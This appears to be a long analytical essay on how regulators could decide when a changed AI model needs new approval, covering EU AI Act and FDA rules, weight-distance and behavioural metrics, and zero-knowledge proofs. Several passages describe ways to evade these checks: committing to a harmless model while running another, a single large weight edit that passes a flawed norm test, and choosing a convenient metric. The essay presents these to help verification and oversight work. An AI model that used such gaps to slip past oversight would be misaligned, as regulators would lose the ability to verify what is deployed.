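The EU and the United States already have legal tests for when a changed AI product needs new approval, but the main ones don't measure the distance between weights.

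The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements before they go on the market. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) adds that, for systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. A small unplanned change could therefore require a new assessment when a planned change to every weight might not.

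The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. It postponed the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The amending law contains another test of identity. If a high-risk system was on the market before its deadline, developers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as further units are of the same "type and model" and the design stays the same. Any significant change to the design ends the exemption. Recital 39, which explains the exemption, doesn't specify whether retraining changes a system's design.

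The amendments also affect who has to supply the evidence. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider, the party responsible for compliance. The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. This could help an inspector who needs both versions of the model, although the law doesn't specifically mention weights.

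CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, shows how hard the definition is to apply. In one case, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then starts using it for internal promotions, adds attendance data and has it analyse video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate it. It finds other changes less clear, such as routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications, or lowering the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering that score could change who gets an interview, but the weight distance would be zero because the model's weights stay the same.

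Another of CERRE's cases involves four AI systems in a hospital. The supplier of one, which estimates surgical risk, recalibrates it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows. A second uses those risk scores to decide when to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. Its warnings may become less reliable, although nobody has changed its weights. When CERRE published the paper in June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification.

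### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI software, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The protocol sets performance criteria for the updated device, and the plan does not cover a change that fails them.

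Both systems set much of the threshold at the first approval. CERRE notes that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment costs more at the start but saves later reassessments. Setting the threshold early also gives a regulator a specific document to compare with what happened afterwards.

A plan can't guarantee how a retrained model will behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Each update therefore still needs testing, even when the regulator has approved that type of update.

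### Compute: a clear rule with large gaps

The definition of substantial modification is hard to apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models, because they have no single intended purpose. The European Commission covers these models in separate guidelines from July 2025, which generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the indicative criterion as whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

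If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it can use a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case all the duties for such models apply.

This rule is appealing because companies can usually calculate their compute from their own records before they start training. But compute is only loosely related to how much a model changes. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, then produced Code Llama by training it on 500 billion more. For models of the same size, compute is roughly proportional to tokens, so the extra training used about 25% of the original compute. That is below the one-third threshold, yet Code Llama's weights ended up about 97% away from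 Llama 2's.

Llemma was trained on 700 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of 35%. But its developers started from Code Llama and added only 200 billion tokens, which is 8% of the 2.5 trillion used to train that model. Llemma would therefore be above the threshold if Llama 2 counted as the original and far below it if Code Llama did. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 falls slightly short of 10²³ operations.

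The rule also does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), explains that further training by the original provider always belongs to the same model's life cycle, however much compute it uses. A registry that copied this rule would never require OpenAI or Anthropic to re-register their own models after retraining them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that when another company modifies a model but stays below the threshold, perhaps nobody has to update the documentation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's thresholds as relatively high.

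### Model families

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that developers register a family of models so that they don't have to register every variant. They note that GPT-3 began as a family of eight models and had grown to at least fifty. A developer would give full details of the family's most capable versions and only the names of the others. This is similar to how the FDA lets several strengths of the same drug share an entry.

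A version needs a full submission if it exceeds the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, training compute, training data or results on tests for dangerous abilities. It also needs one if the developer releases it a few years after the first registration, such as three years. But McKernon and colleagues also require a new family after two years, which seems to make the three-year rule unnecessary. Developers would check their entries twice a year in any case.

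This proposal has the same weakness as comparing each version with the last. If the baseline is always the most capable version so far, four successive increases of 19% would double a model's size (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without requiring a full submission. Measuring from the last full submission would prevent this. A fine-tuned version that had lost its safety training would also need only a name if it had the same size and used little extra compute, unless a test detected a dangerous new ability.

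### Behaviour: close to what matters, but expensive to test

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for measuring behaviour directly, since a change of file format or computer chip need not affect what a model does. One of the two methods they describe is to estimate the model's level in four broad cognitive domains and add up the absolute differences between the old and new levels. If one update raises the first domain by one level and another raises the second by one, the distance from the original is 2, compared with 1.4 for Euclidean distance and 1 for the largest single difference. They prefer the sum because the distances for successive updates add up to the total distance from the original, as long as later updates don't reverse earlier ones.

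The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses CAPA, a score that corrects for the agreement two models would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, by chance they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time. Their expected agreement is therefore about 65.3%. If they agree on 90% of questions, the score is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option instead of only their final answers.

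The two methods can disagree. Two models with equal ability may get different questions wrong, which lowers CAPA but leaves their capability levels the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability levels for general-purpose models because they depend less on the choice of questions. The drawback for a regulator is that a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, can change while its capabilities don't. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring tendencies to future work. They set no threshold for either method and call the choice of threshold a matter for policy and law.

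### Risk and purpose

Hacker and Holweg would ideally count a modification as substantial if it significantly increased a risk such as discrimination or help with building weapons. They cite evidence that even a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways, which undermines any rule based only on the size of a change. But testing every fine-tuned model for every risk would heavily burden small companies.

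As a compromise, they combine the one-third compute rule from the Commission's draft with consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong. Either one alone can make the company a provider. Fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data would normally pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not, however little compute it took. The test also covers changes that don't touch the weights, such as an instruction to produce hate speech or a connection to a nuclear regulator's files.

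The scan takes much less work than full testing, but it relies on people foreseeing the problem. They are least likely to foresee the cases of unexpected misbehaviour that Hacker and Holweg cite against a pure compute rule. Two companies could also reach different conclusions about the same modification, since "major risk" is very open to interpretation.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives a philosophical version of the argument, in which an AI system remains the same if it keeps its intended function, the requirements it must meet to be trustworthy, and the degree to which it meets them. On this account, the conformity assessment describes the original system, and a substantial modification is the point at which it legally becomes a different one.

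Ferrario's example is a hospital system that decides which emergency patients get priority. During an outbreak, the supplier retrains it every night for a month, adds rules to protect older patients and changes how it explains its decisions. Its accuracy stays stable and the supplier insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's criteria, it is a different system because its requirements have changed, unless the supplier had planned for the changes.

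The approach explains why different weights can legally belong to the same system. It still needs a threshold, because someone has to combine accuracy, fairness and other qualities into one level of trustworthiness and decide how much variation to tolerate. Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems used at the same time, such as the face-recognition systems at two airports, are the same.

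### Structure: a trigger for a closer look

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including the interface. The case for using structure starts from this definition, under which any change in the weights is a change to the model, whoever made it and however much money or compute it took. An inspector with access to both sets of weights can check for such a change without knowing the developer's intent, the compute used or which abilities to test.

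That makes a weight distance useful for finding updates that a developer hasn't reported or that exceeded an approved plan, but it can't find changes elsewhere in a system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed components the developers had added, not the underlying model, so comparing the model's weights with the original would not have revealed the problem.

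Structure is also the weakest of the four as a reason to withdraw an approval, because distance alone is not a breach under either the EU's definition of substantial modification or an FDA change plan. A regulator could instead use distance to prompt a closer look, as Gao and colleagues intend LZJD to be used, and decide on re-registration from test results and the system's purpose. False alarms would then do less harm, so calibration would tend to give a lower threshold.

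## Can a distance be proved without revealing the weights?

Under Gao and colleagues' proposal, the developer keeps the weights and the authority gets only a hash. To enforce a distance threshold, the authority has to know whether two secret sets of weights are close enough, which it can't work out from their hashes. It could trust the developer, hire an auditor, rely on secure hardware or demand a cryptographic proof. Gao and colleagues choose the proof, but their account of how it would work is contradictory.

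### How a zero-knowledge proof works

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here the statement might be: "I know two sets of weights that match these two commitments, and the distance between them is at most 5%." Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list four properties that such a system should have:

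- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if it is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of success.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing else about the secret data.
- Succinctness: the proof is much smaller, and much quicker to check, than the calculation it covers.

The prover's software first turns the statement into a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Each entry the proof must satisfy is called a constraint. The software then encodes the list as polynomials, and the verifier checks them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree D can agree at no more than D points, so if the verifier picks from 2²⁵⁶ points, a false claim will almost certainly fail. The prover must commit to the polynomials before learning which point the verifier will pick.

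### The contradiction in the proposal

Gao and colleagues want a proof that the model matches its registry entry. They say the circuit takes the weights W as its secret input and checks both registration hashes, H_w (the SHA-256 hash of W) and the AI-ID derived from it. They also say the circuit does not compute the full hash of W, because this is infeasible for large models. These statements conflict because SHA-256 processes its input 64 bytes at a time and each step needs the previous step's result, so a circuit that checks H_w against W has to process all of W.

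If the circuit leaves out that check, the proof covers only the 32-byte value H_w. The registration procedure writes H_w into the registry, so anyone could copy it and produce a valid proof without having the model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that hashing a model with a billion weights would take billions of constraints, days of computing and hundreds of gigabytes of memory. They put the practical limit of existing tools at roughly 10 to 50 million weights. Their estimate for hashing looks too low. A typical SHA-256 circuit needs about 25,000 constraints for each 64-byte block, and a billion BF16 weights fill 31 million blocks, so the hash would need nearly 800 billion constraints. At the 10,000 to 50,000 constraints per second they assume, the proof would take between six months and two and a half years.

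The usual solution is a commitment designed for proofs. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) hashed the weights inside the proof with Poseidon, a hash function well suited to proof circuits. Many newer systems use polynomial commitments, which let the prover reveal a polynomial's value at one point and prove that the value is correct. Checking that the weights match the commitment can still be slow. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) found that this check took more than 90% of the proving time for some models. Its method reduced the overhead for VGG, an image model, from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

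With commitments of this kind, the limit of 50 million weights is out of date. Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, plus a one-off commitment that takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. They added up separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof could take longer. *zkComposer* (2026) still describes proving times in real deployments as substantial.

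A registry could store a proof-friendly commitment next to the SHA-256 hash, but someone would have to check once that both came from the same weights. This would fix the proof of possession, but that proof applies only to an unchanged model. A fine-tuned model within the threshold would fail it because its weights no longer match H_w. Gao and colleagues intend to build "acceptable drift thresholds" into the circuit, but they don't explain how. Enforcing such a threshold requires a proof that covers two models at once.

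### Proving a limit on the change

Shang, Yu and Chen propose such a proof in *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (2026). The original provider publishes a commitment to the base model, and the fine-tuner publishes a commitment to the new version. Each commitment includes a secret random number, so nobody can identify the model by hashing likely candidates. The fine-tuner then proves that the difference between the two models' weights satisfies a policy set by the verifier. For each tensor, the policy can limit the rank or norm of the change, or the number of weights changed.

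The rank proof uses the fact that a matrix of rank r is a sum of r simple products. Suppose the change to a tensor is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), which has rank 1. Using its entries as coefficients gives a polynomial that splits into two factors:

1 + 2X + 2Y + 4XY = (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y)

The prover commits to both models and to the factors. The verifier then picks random values for X and Y, and the prover reveals each polynomial's value at that point. At X = 3 and Y = 5, both sides equal 77. If the true rank is higher than claimed, no choice of factors can make the two sides equal everywhere. For a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor, the chance that the verifier misses the mismatch is below 2⁻²⁴³.

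This test needs the rank to be exact, but saving a model in BF16 after merging an adapter rounds each weight separately, which usually raises the rank of the change to nearly the maximum. To pass the test, the developer would have to commit to the unrounded weights, which differ slightly from the ones in use. The revealed values also leak slightly more than they should, because anyone with a suspected copy of either model could compute its value at the same point and check whether it matches.

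To prove that at most k weights changed, the prover commits to the changes and to a list of ones and zeros that marks their positions. The prover shows that the list contains at most k ones and that the declared changes are zero wherever the list has a zero. The verifier then chooses a random multiplier for each weight. The sum of the multiplied differences between the two models must equal the sum of the multiplied declared changes. An undeclared change would almost certainly make the sums differ.

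The proof was 15 KB for a limit of 100 changes and 30 KB for 200, or about 150 bytes per change. If that rate held, a proof that 10% of an 8-billion-weight model had changed would be 120 GB, more than seven times the size of the model. The method is therefore much better suited to small edits than to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### An error in the norm theorem

In the norm proof, the verifier assigns a random plus or minus sign to every entry of the change, and the prover adds up the signed entries. In the earlier example with four weights, the change was (0.01, 0, −0.01, 0). The total is 0 half the time and ±0.02 the other half, so its square averages 0.0002, which equals the square of the norm.

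The prover does this for m sets of random signs and proves that each total is between −τ and τ, without revealing it. For a norm limit ε and an error rate δ, Shang and colleagues set

m = ⌈4 ln(1/δ) / ε²⌉ and τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ))

Setting ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 gives 19 sets of signs and τ ≈ 4.06. By their theorem, a change with a norm above about 1.34 passes at most 1% of the time.

The proof of this theorem is wrong. It uses an inequality that limits how often a total can be unusually large, which protects honest developers from failing by bad luck. But catching a dishonest developer requires showing that a large change often produces a large total. The full proof in the appendix applies the inequality to the wrong event, and the next step also reasons in the wrong direction.

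A developer can produce a counterexample by changing one weight by 4 and leaving the rest alone. Every total is 4 or −4, so its absolute value is below 4.06 and the change always passes, even though the norm of the change is about three times what the theorem allows.

The test is also weak when the change is spread over many weights. The totals then roughly follow a bell curve, and an original calculation using that approximation gives a detection rate of only about 4.5% at a norm of 1.34, rising to 99% at a norm of about 3.3.

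Shang and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit this calculation. They report that, with 40 sets of signs and δ = 0.005, the test caught 498 of 500 changes whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. With their formula for τ, it should have caught only about 13%, so the program they ran presumably differs from the method they describe. Their formula for m is also odd because it depends on the units. For the limit of 3.0 that they use for GPT-2, it gives just three sets of signs at the same error rate, yet they used 40.

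### Better tests for the norm

The test works much better if the verifier caps the sum of the squared totals instead of each total separately. By the same bell-curve calculation, 40 sets of signs would then catch about 88% of changes at 1.5 times the limit, while still failing only 0.5% of developers exactly at the limit.

Beullens and Seiler's *LaBRADOR* uses a version that works for any change, even to a single weight. It takes 256 totals with random multipliers of −1, 0 or 1. The squares of these totals add up to 128 times the squared norm on average, and the chance that their sum is less than 30 times the squared norm is around 2⁻¹²⁸. A verifier who accepts any sum up to 128ε² can be confident that the true norm is at most √(128/30), or about 2.07, times ε. To guarantee that a change stays below 5%, a regulator would have to set ε at about 2.4%. An honest developer right at the limit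 would pass only half the time, but could ask for new multipliers. This version reveals the totals, so it would need extra masking to be zero-knowledge.

More totals narrow the gap. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) describes RiseFL, a system for checking updates when many people train a model together. With 1,000 totals, an update at 1.2 times the limit will probably pass, but one at 1.4 times will almost certainly fail. The method can also limit the distance from a public anchor or the cosine similarity. Committing to a million weights and producing the proof took about 80 seconds on a laptop processor. If the time grew in proportion, 8 billion weights would take about a week.

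A norm limit can also be proved exactly. *Armadillo* (2025) does this using the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. If the limit is 7 and the change is (5, 3), then 7² − (5² + 3²) = 15, and 15 = 3² + 2² + 1² + 1². The prover shows that four such numbers exist without revealing them. If the change were over the limit, the difference would be negative and could not be a sum of four squares.

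### Does a short proof need a structured change?

Shang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the proof's length. If a policy allows changes to a fixed share of the n weights, smaller than a quarter, in any positions, the proof must grow in proportion to n. Otherwise, one person could use a short proof to tell another whether their two lists of numbers differed in a few places or in at least three times as many. An earlier result in communication theory shows that this is impossible with messages much shorter than the lists.

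This bound only covers proofs that would stop a cheater with unlimited computing power. Most practical systems assume that breaking the cryptography would take too long, and their proofs can be short even for unstructured changes. Shang and colleagues compare their norm test with one such system, the general-purpose Groth16, whose norm proof is 192 bytes for a tensor of any size. But they put the time needed to produce that proof at about 11 hours for a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor, compared with 19 seconds for their own test.

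### The GPT-2 test

Shang and colleagues tried all three proofs on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with a rank-8 adapter:

| Part of the model | Limit | Tensors | Proof size | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rank 8 | 48 | 106 KB | 1.4 minutes |
| Feed-forward | Norm 3.0 | 24 | 1.6 MB | 4.6 minutes |
| Embedding | 200 changed weights | 1 | 30 KB | 12 seconds |

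The complete proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the difference between the two models, and took 10.5 milliseconds to check. Lowering the rank limit to 4 made every attention tensor fail, as it should.

The prototype only simulates its polynomial commitments, so these figures show that the proofs could be compact, but not how fast a secure version would run. The comparison with Groth16 has the same weakness. The norm result also depends on the faulty test. Shang and colleagues report changes with norms of 0.3 to 2.9 in layers that had no adapter, which is surprising because adapter training normally leaves those layers frozen.

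*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that the developer followed a declared training procedure on a committed dataset, which could suit a regulator who has approved a change plan in advance. Liang and colleagues instead prove how well the committed model performs on text that the auditor chooses afterwards. An authority could combine such a proof with a distance limit to check both structure and behaviour.

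### Which metrics are easy to prove?

Lycklama and colleagues explain that additions and multiplications translate directly into a circuit, but checking whether one number is smaller than another is harder. In Liang and colleagues' benchmarks on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the large matrix multiplications outside attention took only about 4 to 6 seconds out of a total of 41 to 59. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, took 56% to 64% of the total. In *RoFL*, another system for checking shared training, proofs that numbers lie within a range accounted for most of the verifier's work.

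The ratings below are inferred from these results and from how each metric works.

| Metric | What the circuit has to do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Euclidean distance | Add up squares and make one comparison | Low |
| Cosine similarity | Compute three dot products, check a sign and make one comparison | Low |
| Norm of each tensor | Add up squares | Low |
| Number of changed weights | Mark each weight as changed or unchanged | Medium |
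| Singular values | Check a decomposition that the prover supplies | Medium |
| Distance after matching neurons | Check a reordering that the prover supplies, then compute the distance | Medium |
| Largest single change | Make a comparison for every weight | High |
| Bit distance | Split every weight into 16 bits | High |
| SHA-256 hash of each tensor | Carry out every step of the hash | Very high |
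| LZJD | Follow the parser through the whole file, then hash and sort the substrings | Very high |

The circuit can check relative distance without a square root or a division by testing whether ‖v − w‖² ≤ t²‖w‖² for a threshold t. To bound the largest single change, *RoFL* (2021) checked only a random sample of the weights, which reduced the work considerably and gave almost the same protection in its setting. A regulator should be more cautious about sampling, because a sample could easily miss an edit to a handful of weights.

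To prove a distance that involves matching neurons, the developer can search for the best order outside the circuit and prove only that the chosen order is valid and gives a small distance. If a better order exists, the true distance is even smaller. LZJD has no such shortcut because each cut depends on all the substrings the parser has already collected. This makes LZJD, which Gao and colleagues chose for screening, one of the hardest metrics to combine with their proofs.

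### Is the committed model the one in use?

A distance proof covers only the weights in the two commitments, so the developer could commit to a harmless version and run another. To rule this out, the regulator would need proof that the service's answers came from the committed weights, and producing that proof still takes a lot of computation for large models.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work by proving only a sample of the calculation. They divided one run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and proved five of them in 21 minutes. The sample always includes the first and last parts, so only three come from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 were false, the sample would catch it 1.9% of the time. Catching the same fault with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. Lim and Yong do not claim that their system is zero-knowledge.

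Lim and Yong also prove statements about a copy of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. In their accuracy test, the copy chose the same next token as the original only about 85% of the time. A regulator who registers one version and receives proofs about the other would have to decide whether they count as the same model.

Proofs also require some trust. The circuit has to express the right rule, and some systems depend on starting parameters that a trustworthy group must generate. Anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create those parameters could forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated their parameters locally, which is fine for measuring speed but not for regulation.

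### A trusted auditor or secure hardware

An auditor who can see both models can compute any metric, including those that would take too much computation to prove. An audit is much simpler than a proof, but the developer has to trust the auditor to keep the weights safe, and the regulator has to trust the auditor to report the result honestly. Having the auditor work at the developer's premises would reduce the risk of a leak.

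*RAI2*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, describes a third-party audit that avoids handing over the weights. A model's owner registers a commitment with a trusted third party. If the owner later suspects someone of copying the model, the third party sends random inputs to the suspect's model and estimates the similarity from its outputs. In one test on images, this method classified fine-tuned models with 99.75% accuracy. Dong and colleagues chose it because owners worry about leaks and because a suspect might submit a different model for inspection. But the score is meant to recognise a fine-tuned copy as related to the original, so it would suit a lineage dispute better than a re-registration threshold.

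With secure hardware, a protected part of a processor loads both models, runs the comparison and signs the result, together with hashes of the models and of the comparison program. The regulator checks the signature and never receives the weights, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the protection of the signing key and the program. A flaw in the chip could expose the weights or allow someone to forge results. If the hardware also runs the model for customers, the same signed report can identify the weights in use, which a distance proof alone can't do.

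Gao and colleagues accept that digital signatures or platform attestations may be enough when customers reach a model only through a central service. They reserve zero-knowledge proofs for systems that must prove their identity without a trusted intermediary. Most commercial language models run in a few companies' data centres, so an auditor or secure hardware would probably be more practical for them today.

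## How could a regulator replace the metric and keep the identifiers?

Gao and colleagues are right that a regulator could change the metric and keep the identifiers, because neither the commitment nor the AI-ID depends on LZJD. Other parts of the system would need more work than the proposal suggests, and the regulator could not switch some models to the new metric because nobody kept their registered weights.

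### What can stay and what has to change

Suppose an authority replaces LZJD with relative weight distance, ‖v − w‖ / ‖w‖.

| Part of the system | Effect of the new metric |
|---|---|
| Commitment (H_w) | None |
| AI-ID and readable label | None |
| Registry | Keeps its entries but needs new fields |
| Checkpoints | None |
| Consequences of a failed check | None |
| Reading the model | The program decodes tensors instead of reading raw bytes |
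| Comparison program and its parameters | New |
| Threshold | New |
| Reference data | The anchor's full weights in place of an LZJD digest |
| Proof circuit | New, if the circuit checks the distance |

Gao and colleagues want the drift threshold built into the proof circuit, so replacing the metric could also require changes to parts that would otherwise stay the same. The registry and the credential inside each copy of the model both hold data for checking the circuit's proofs. If the circuit contains an LZJD rule, the authority would probably have to replace that data in the registry and in every copy in use. Two separate proofs would avoid this, one showing that the model matches its commitment and the other that its distance is acceptable. The distance proof could also take the threshold as an input from the verifier, so that lowering it from 5% to 4% wouldn't require a new circuit.

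Cryptographers have decades of experience with this kind of replacement. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains NIST's guidance on replacing cryptographic algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. One technique is to put a standard interface between an application and its cryptography. For example, an email program calls a library to encrypt a message, and only the library contains the algorithm. With well-chosen default settings, the program can make the same call whether the library uses AES-CCM or AES-GCM, two methods that encrypt data and detect tampering.

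A registry could use a similar interface. The inspector's software would submit an anchor and a current model and receive one of three answers: within the threshold, above it, or not comparable. The analogy with encryption is limited because two encryption methods can work on the same message, while two metrics can need different inputs. LZJD can compare two digests of about 4 KB each, but weight distance needs two complete models.

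### A registry record that names its metric

A 32-byte hash could come from SHA-256, from SHA-512 cut to half its length, or from several other functions, and nobody can tell which from the bytes alone. Multiformats' *Self-describing hashes* describes Multihash, a format that solves this by putting two short numbers in front of the hash, one for the function and one for the length. In hexadecimal, a SHA-256 hash starts with 12 20, where 12 is the code for SHA-256 and 20 means 32 bytes. A SHA-512 hash cut to the same length starts with 13 20.

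The labels matter most when a system has to change. Multiformats gives the example of scripts that assume every hash in Git, a tool for tracking changes to software, is a 160-bit SHA-1 hash. These scripts may fail without warning when the hash function or length changes. The commitment in Gao and colleagues' registry is also an unlabelled 64-character string. An unlabelled similarity score would be even more ambiguous.

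Someone has to maintain the list of codes. *The Multihash Data Format* (Benet, Sporny and Caballero, 2024) proposed an official list that marks each function as active or draft. The document expired in April 2025 with its security section still blank, and its table lists the function SHA3-384 twice under different codes. A list of metrics would need more careful editing, because two inspectors who read the same code differently could reach opposite decisions about a model.

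A metric also has more settings than a hash function, and leaving settings unstated can cause problems. Barker and colleagues give an example from version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, where some combinations of algorithms didn't specify a key length. This made it easier to move to longer keys, but it also led to systems that couldn't work together. Barker and colleagues recommend that communicating systems explicitly agree on anything the algorithm's identifier doesn't specify.

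A registry record could therefore look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| Name | LZJD | Relative weight distance |
| Version | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Parameters | 1,024 hashes of 32 bits each | Convert to FP32, pair tensors by name, include every tensor |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Reference | Digest in the registry | Anchor's full weights, held by an escrow agent |
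| In force | Until 31 December 2028 | From 1 January 2028 |

The version field distinguishes a corrected program from the original, which would have helped with the sdhash bug described earlier. ISO's *Information and documentation — International Standard Content Code (ISCC)* (2024), a standard for identifying digital content, also puts a version field in each code's header, along with the type and length.

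A regulation could refer to "the approved metric" and leave the details to a technical annex. Barker and colleagues note that some standards bodies similarly publish a protocol in one document and its approved algorithms in another, so that they can update the algorithms without rewriting the protocol.

The record should also specify which metric applies to a model. Otherwise, the developer could pick whichever gave the more convenient answer. Barker and colleagues warn of a similar problem in security protocols called a downgrade attack, in which an attacker interferes with the negotiation between two computers so that they settle on a weak algorithm. Their remedy is to protect the negotiation against tampering. In a registry, the authority's signature would protect the record in the same way.

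### Why 0.2 on one scale has no equivalent on another

No formula can convert a regulator's existing LZJD threshold to the new scale, because pairs of models with the same LZJD can have very different weight distances.

An LZJD of 0.2 means the two files have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and about 11% of the substrings in each are missing from the other. Suppose all the changes are in a few tensors that hold 11% of the weights. The developer may have moved each of those weights to the next BF16 value, a change of about 0.5%, or retrained the tensors from scratch. Either would change nearly every substring in that part of the file, so LZJD would be about 0.2 in both cases, ignoring any shift in where the parser cuts the file. But the relative weight distance would be about 0.2% after the tiny adjustments and 47% after the retraining.

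Conversely, LZJD can be high even when the weight distance is zero, as in the earlier case of a BF16 model saved in FP32.

The two scores might rise together within a narrow group, such as BF16 language models lightly fine-tuned in the same way. An authority could measure that relationship, but it would have no reason to expect it to hold for pruned or quantised models.

### A migration from LZJD to weight distance

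The authority would start by publishing the specification, together with test cases and their expected answers. Even a tiny test case can expose a disagreement. In exact arithmetic, the earlier example with four weights has a relative distance of 2.09%. BF16 can't represent numbers such as 0.51 and 0.09 exactly, however, and saving the same example in BF16 changes the answer to 2.29%. The authority should therefore publish the test files themselves, since a list of rounded numbers would leave room for both answers. Other useful cases would include:

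- a BF16 model and the same model saved in FP32, which should give exactly zero
- two files with the same tensors in a different order, which should also give zero
- a model with extra vocabulary entries, which should give the distance over the shared rows and a count of the new ones
- a model with an added layer, which should give "not comparable" instead of a number.

Next, the authority would score a shared set of model pairs with both metrics. It would set the new threshold from experts' judgements of those pairs, in the way described earlier, and not from the old threshold. The following invented results are for 200 past updates:

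| | Weight distance up to 5% | Weight distance above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| LZJD up to 0.80 | 70 | 6 |
| LZJD above 0.80 | 94 | 30 |

LZJD flags 124 of the updates and weight distance flags 36. The authority could lower the weight-distance threshold until it also flagged 124, but they would not be the same updates. The authority would be sending 88 more updates for review only to match the old total.

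The updates on which the two metrics disagree deserve more attention than the totals. The 94 that only LZJD flags could be file-format changes and light fine-tuning. The six that only weight distance flags could be updates in which the developer replaced one component. For example, retraining 5% of the weights from scratch would produce an LZJD of only about 0.10 but a weight distance of about 32%.

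The authority would then run both metrics on new updates for a period, such as a year. The safest rule is to review an update if either metric flags it. If new updates followed the same pattern as the old ones, 130 in every 200 would go to review, only six more than with LZJD alone. Experts would examine every update on which the metrics disagreed, including the 94 that the new metric would have let through. If they found that three of those had lost a safeguard, the authority would have to lower the threshold or, where the changes in the weights were tiny, add a behavioural test that every update must pass.

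Hybrid algorithms in cryptography work on the same principle. Barker and colleagues explain that a system can combine an established algorithm with a newer one designed to resist quantum computers, on the assumption that at least one will stay secure. They caution that this can require a second transition later to remove the older algorithm. A registry would also face a second transition, so it should announce the old metric's end date at the start.

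Some models will have kept their approval under LZJD even though their weight distance is above 5%. Withdrawing these approvals immediately when the metric changes would punish developers who had followed the rules. The authority could let each approval stand until the model's next update or a fixed date, whichever comes first.

Without a firm end date, old methods can stay in use for decades. According to Barker and colleagues, moving completely from the encryption algorithm Triple DES to its successor AES took 23 years. Researchers found a weakness in SHA-1 in 2005, and the next year NIST urged US agencies to stop relying on it for digital signatures by the end of 2010. NIST now recommends phasing it out completely by the end of 2030. The main obstacle was that many separate systems had to keep working together. A single registry under one authority should be able to switch much faster.

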